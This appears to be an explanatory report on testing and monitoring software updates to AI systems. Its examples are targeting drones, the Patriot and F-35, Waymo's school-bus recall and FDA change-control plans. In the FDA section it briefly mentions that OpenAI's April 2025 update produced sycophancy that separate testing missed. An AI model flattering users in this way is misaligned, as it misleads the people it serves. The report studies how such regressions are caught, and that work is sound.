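*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on self-driving vehicles, notes that a simulator update can make some conditions more realistic while altering others. If engineers retrain the driving software, a simulator flaw that did not affect the old model may affect the new one. The review recommends keeping the data used to judge a system separate from the data used to train it or adjust the simulator. It leaves open how much physical testing engineers can safely skip after an update, and proposes experiments to measure the effort saved and count the wrong verdicts missed.

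Changing the program that scores a model's answers can change a test's result. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns to predict what happens next in a video. Each of 506 tests paired a physically possible event with an impossible one, and the model had to pick the possible one under four settings, such as different video lengths. The researchers then changed only the scoring program.

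Correcting a fault raised accuracy from 48.3 to 48.5 percent but changed the outcome of 11 tests. A second, deliberate revision raised accuracy to 51.1 percent and changed 214 outcomes, 114 of them for the worse. Accuracy rose even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in a two-all tie between the settings and the calculation left ties out. In 43 of the 114 cases, the majority verdict stayed the same but the model passed under fewer settings, so comparing only right and wrong answers would have missed them.

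These were two revisions to one test program, and the researchers devised their method of comparison after seeing the changes, so the numbers don't show how common such shifts are. But the precaution takes little work. If an army saves the old model, it can rerun both versions whenever it changes the simulator or the scoring, and compare only results from the same setup.

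## Monitoring a fix after release

A fix that passes every test may still cause errors in conditions the testers did not think to include. Monitoring keeps looking for these errors while units use the new version. Most monitoring methods come from civilian companies, whose products send back data all day. The same calculations apply to weapons, but armed forces often lack the necessary data, sometimes because nobody chose to record it.

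### Releasing a new model in steps

Suppose an army has 100 units flying the drone that looks for armoured vehicles, and its developers have retrained the model to stop marking tractors. They first record each unit's configuration, including thresholds and local changes. Without that record, they could mistake the effect of a menu option for the effect of the update. For a language model, the record should also cover the supplier's model version and the documents the model searches. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that changes to these can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

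The next step is shadow running, in which the new model receives the same live pictures as the old one, but operators see only the old model's alerts. If the drone's computer can't run both models at once, the unit can save the footage and run the new model on it after landing. Shadow running protects people from the new model's mistakes, but it can't show how crews would react to the new alerts. If the model steers the camera, shadow running also can't show where the new version would point it.

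The army then releases the update in stages, first to a few units and later to the rest. A small stage may miss a rare fault. Suppose the new software freezes on one flight in 500 and each unit makes five flights a day. Two units make 70 flights in a week, which gives a 13 percent chance of seeing the fault. Twenty units make 1,400 flights in two weeks, which raises the chance to 94 percent.

A stage must also include the longest periods of continuous use. The clock error at Dhahran made a Patriot battery lose its targets only after about 20 hours of running, so the battery would not have lost a Scud even in a hundred eight-hour trials.

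During each stage, staff watch a set of indicators and order a rollback, a return to the previous version, if any indicator passes its limit. They should set the limits before the release, because people who have worked on a fix for months can usually find a reason to delay a rollback.

### Comparing versions when nobody knows the truth

Staff in the field often don't know what an object really was, but if they run both versions they can always count how often the answers differ. Every negative flip is also a disagreement, because one answer is right and the other wrong. It follows that

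negative flip rate ≤ disagreement rate.

Suppose the drones film 20,000 objects in 20 days, and the two versions disagree about whether to raise an alert on 80 of them. The update has then caused new errors on at most 80 objects, or 0.4 percent of the total, whatever the right answers are. If analysts take two minutes to identify an object, they can check all 80 in under three hours and find every negative flip in the footage. Checking all 20,000 objects would take them 667 hours.

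Disagreement between the two versions doesn't reveal errors they share. If both miss vehicles under camouflage nets, they agree about those vehicles. If the enemy introduces a decoy that both misidentify, false alarms rise while disagreement stays the same. Low disagreement is therefore evidence that the update changed little, but the drone may still be inaccurate. High disagreement isn't necessarily bad, because an updated model that no longer marks tractors will disagree with an old one that does.

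The army therefore needs other indicators too, and each of them can mislead.

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between versions | The update changed more than its developers intended | It leaves out shared errors |
| Operators' overrides | The model is making new errors | Operators may reject good alerts that look unfamiliar, or stop checking bad ones |
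| Resets | The software has become unstable | Crews may not report them |
| False alarms | The model confuses new kinds of object, or the threshold is too low | Staff know only about alerts that somebody checked |
| Missed targets found later | The model overlooks things it used to find | Staff know only about targets they found in another way |
| Faults reopened after repair | The fix was incomplete | Another fault may have the same symptom |

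Software can also monitor the pictures a model receives. Afdideh and colleagues note that it can often detect a change in a model's inputs, such as the arrival of snow, without labels. But if the right answers have changed, engineers usually need expensive new labels to correct the model.

### Data that nobody recorded

The Patriot of 1991 had no built-in performance recorder. Portable recorders were available, but according to GAO, American commanders decided against using them because they believed a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders, and the data showed that the radar's search area drifted as the system ran.

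The American commanders' fear of a shutdown was reasonable, because attaching a recorder also changes a system's configuration, and a shutdown during a Scud attack could be fatal. But GAO mentions no shutdown of the Israeli systems, and six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so the Army could have tried a recorder on one of them first.

The Army also needed to analyze the recorded data, but it did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run. After the war, it ran endurance tests on the system to check that long running times caused no other problems.

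The F-35 has a similar gap today. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E reports that the maintenance tracking system cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have historically underreported them after landing. The reliability figures therefore don't accurately reflect how unstable the software is. The test office recommended automatic logging in its reports for fiscal 2022 through 2025.

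Underreporting can hide a regression completely if pilots report a smaller share of problems after the software changes. Suppose pilots make ten resets per 100 flights with the old version and report half of them. With the new version they make 20 but report only a quarter, because they have grown used to resets. The records show five resets per 100 flights for both versions, although the real number has doubled.

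### How long it takes to notice a doubled error rate

Suppose the drone's old model was wrong about 2 objects in 1,000 and the new one is wrong about 4. Staff check a random sample of objects each day. The number they need to check is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise. With rates of 0.002 and 0.004, n is about 4,000. At 20 checked objects a day, that takes 200 days.

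In a sample of 4,000, staff would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. A practical rule is to roll back the fix at the 13th error. A model no worse than the old one would reach 13 errors about 6 percent of the time, and a model with double the error rate would do so about 81 percent of the time. Staff can check the count every day without increasing the chance of a false alarm, because the count never goes down.

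| Error rate after the update, up from 2 per 1,000 | Objects to check | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per 1,000 | About 14,000 | Nearly two years |
| 4 per 1,000 | About 4,000 | 200 days |
| 10 per 1,000 | About 400 | 20 days |

A random sample therefore reveals a disastrous update within weeks, but a moderately bad one may be out of date by the time staff notice. They can detect bad updates much sooner by checking the objects on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the drones film 1,000 objects a day. Each day, the new model makes three errors that the old one would not and corrects one of the old model's errors, so the error rate rises from 2 to 4 per 1,000. The versions then disagree on four objects a day, and staff check all four.

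If the new model were as accurate as the old one, new errors and corrections would be equally common. Staff could decide to roll back if at least 16 of the first 23 disagreements are new errors. This rule has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the doubled rate, about the same as before, but it takes six days instead of 200 and only four checks a day. However, the army has to run both versions, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each object they disagree on, which is often a hard one.

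An error that could kill many people needs a separate rule. One confirmed case of a bus marked as an armoured vehicle proves little about the error rate, but it is reason enough to stop the release and compare the new version's output with the old version's on the same footage.

### Separating the update from the enemy

Errors may rise after an update because of the update itself or because, for example, the enemy changed its camouflage in the same week. An army can separate the two causes by updating only some of its units, such as half, and comparing their error rates with those of units still on the old version.

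| Errors per 1,000 objects | Before the update | After the update | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the new version | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Units still on the old version | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Errors also rose in units using the old version, so changed conditions probably caused three of the four extra errors and the update caused one. Without the comparison, the army might have blamed the update for all four and gone back to the old version, which was failing nearly as often.

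The calculation assumes that both groups face similar conditions. If the units in the hardest fighting receive the update first, the update will look worse than it is. The army should therefore choose the first units at random, or at least include several from each sector. If an update takes two weeks to reach every unit, choosing the order at random provides a comparison during those weeks with little added delay.

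However, the comparison requires staff to check many more objects, because they have to measure the error rate in both groups instead of relying on a known rate for the old version. Detecting a rise from 2 to 4 errors per 1,000 takes about 9,200 objects in each group, more than four times the total needed with a known rate. Running both versions on the same footage takes far fewer, but the divided release is useful for detecting effects that footage can't reveal, such as operators trusting the new alerts too much.

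### Waymo's school-bus fix

Few people outside a company can check whether its software fix worked. A school district in Austin, Texas, could because it had its own cameras. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis there. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the buses' signals were still on.

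The fault was itself a regression. As Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains, the software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, it sometimes determined that the car was in the school bus's way and moved the car on. The change had exposed a hidden dependence between two parts of the software.

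Waymo's monitoring worked fairly quickly. Most cars received the release in mid-September, and the company's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a repair outside its normal schedule, which it installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

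The district had meanwhile collected its own evidence from cameras, which it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 20 November, Austin ISD told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the cameras had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at school travel times.

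Those five violations were weaker evidence than they seemed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 videos covered the period from 19 August to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November. The five cars might still have been running the old software. The district would have needed to know which version each car was running at the time to tell. The period also began a month before Waymo's first known case of the fault, so some of the early violations may have had other causes.

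Waymo kept its cars on the road. It said they now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). People often break this law; Ekbatani reports that the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. But comparing the cars with people does not show whether the new software was better than the old, and Waymo's report gives no rates from before and after the fix.

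Violations after 17 November were much stronger evidence that the problem remained. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, when a car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. This trial had little chance of reproducing a violation that the whole local fleet committed once or twice a week. Two or three more violations followed.

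By mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24, five more than in November. It is hard to tell from this whether the fix helped. At the old rate, there would have been about eight violations in the five or six school weeks since the repair, allowing for holidays. Even if the fix had no effect, five or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The number of cars on the road may also have changed.

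One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how the car stopped for the bus on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. On the district's cameras, this looked like the old fault coming back, but the car had stopped correctly and a person had given it a wrong answer. An army that counts only a repaired drone's wrong alerts could likewise mistake a human error for the return of an old fault.

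The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relied partly on the district's work. Writing for the agency in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited the 19 incidents when asking Waymo whether it had an appropriate fix. Waymo filed a formal recall in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo completed the repair.

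That does not mean the repair made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and a year has passed since the repair, so more incidents could have occurred at a lower rate. NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The same article quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that cars kept passing school buses after the fix and that at least one did so for a new reason.

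### Changes approved in advance

Waymo decided when its repair was ready and what counted as success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can settle such questions with a manufacturer before a device is changed. A company normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (FDA, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes without applying again.

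The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, how often the company expects to make them, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals. The second sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and install updates, and the criteria each new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks. FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. If a retrained model fails its criteria, the company has departed from the plan and will probably need a new authorisation to install it.

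Several of the requirements deal directly with regressions. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, a change must not degrade specifications it was not meant to affect. The firm adds that the procedures for updates include monitoring in real use and criteria for rollback, and that the company must assess the planned changes in combination as well as individually. This last requirement addresses a real danger, because OpenAI tested the changes in its April 2025 update separately and missed the sycophancy they produced together.

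A plan for the drone might allow monthly retraining on more pictures of vehicles it already recognises. It could require each version to pass a test on 300 buses, limit negative flips on friendly vehicles and set the number of errors that triggers a rollback. Adding a new kind of target would fall outside the plan and need separate approval. Commanders could then receive routine updates quickly because the limits on errors would already be agreed.

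The medical plans are evidence that a regulator can approve changes this way, but FDA's guidance contains no figures on how many regressions they prevent. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found companies' submissions often omit technical details outsiders would need to judge a model's reliability. Unlike a hospital, the army also faces an enemy. It can't describe next month's decoy in advance, so its plan would have to set the tests for a new version without knowing exactly what that version will learn from retraining.

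### Monitoring in war

Jamming can cut a drone off from the network, and a drone's recordings are lost when it crashes, so the missing data are not a random sample. Suppose 80 of 100 drones return and their recordings contain two serious errors, a rate of 2.5 percent. If the 20 lost drones made six more, perhaps because such errors led to their loss, the true rate is 8 percent. A bad update could even appear to reduce errors if it caused crashes that destroyed the recordings. Staff should therefore count losses separately for each software version, even when they don't know the cause.

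Units also need to be able to roll back without a connection. Waymo owns its cars and could install a repair in all of them within two weeks, but a military unit under jamming may not receive an order to return to the old version. It should therefore carry a copy of that version and the limits for switching back to it. Switching may also take time. Each change to the Patriot's software in 1991 shut a battery down for at least one to two hours, during which it could not defend anything.

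Military secrecy rules out monitoring by outsiders like Austin's school district, whose cameras produced a record that Waymo did not control. An army could assign some of this monitoring to people who did not build or order the fix, such as an independent test office. The artillery crews who receive the drone's alerts also have records of what they fired at and what they later found there. If developers lack clearance to see these records, someone with clearance needs to label the errors and give the developers at least the counts.

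Known right answers are the hardest shortage to remedy. Cameras recorded Waymo's cars breaking a law with a clear test, whereas a soldier may never learn whether a vehicle hidden in trees was a tank. If staff can check only five random objects a day, detecting a doubled error rate takes more than two years, far longer than battlefield conditions stay the same. They should use most of their checks on objects the two versions disagree about and on alerts that could lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. They should also check a small random sample to find errors that both versions make, which the other checks miss.

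A rollback can also bring back a known danger. In the earlier example of the camouflage nets, the unit lost two vehicles a week with the old model and 0.4 with the new one. If the new model has another fault, returning to the old model saves vehicles only if that fault causes the loss of more than 1.6 vehicles a week. The old model may also perform worse than it did before, because an enemy that has learnt that the drone overlooks nets will be using more. And if the update closed a security hole, a rollback reopens it.

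The army may then do better to keep the new version and restrict its use. Waymo did this twice in 2026. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened the weather limits on their use and updated their maps while it developed a repair, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted motorway driving for cars that might enter closed construction zones there, according to another NHTSA notice. A unit whose new drone model mistakes buses for armoured vehicles could likewise use it only in open country and require a second look at every alert near a road. The unit would have to record these restrictions as part of the model's configuration so that the next update doesn't remove them unnoticed.
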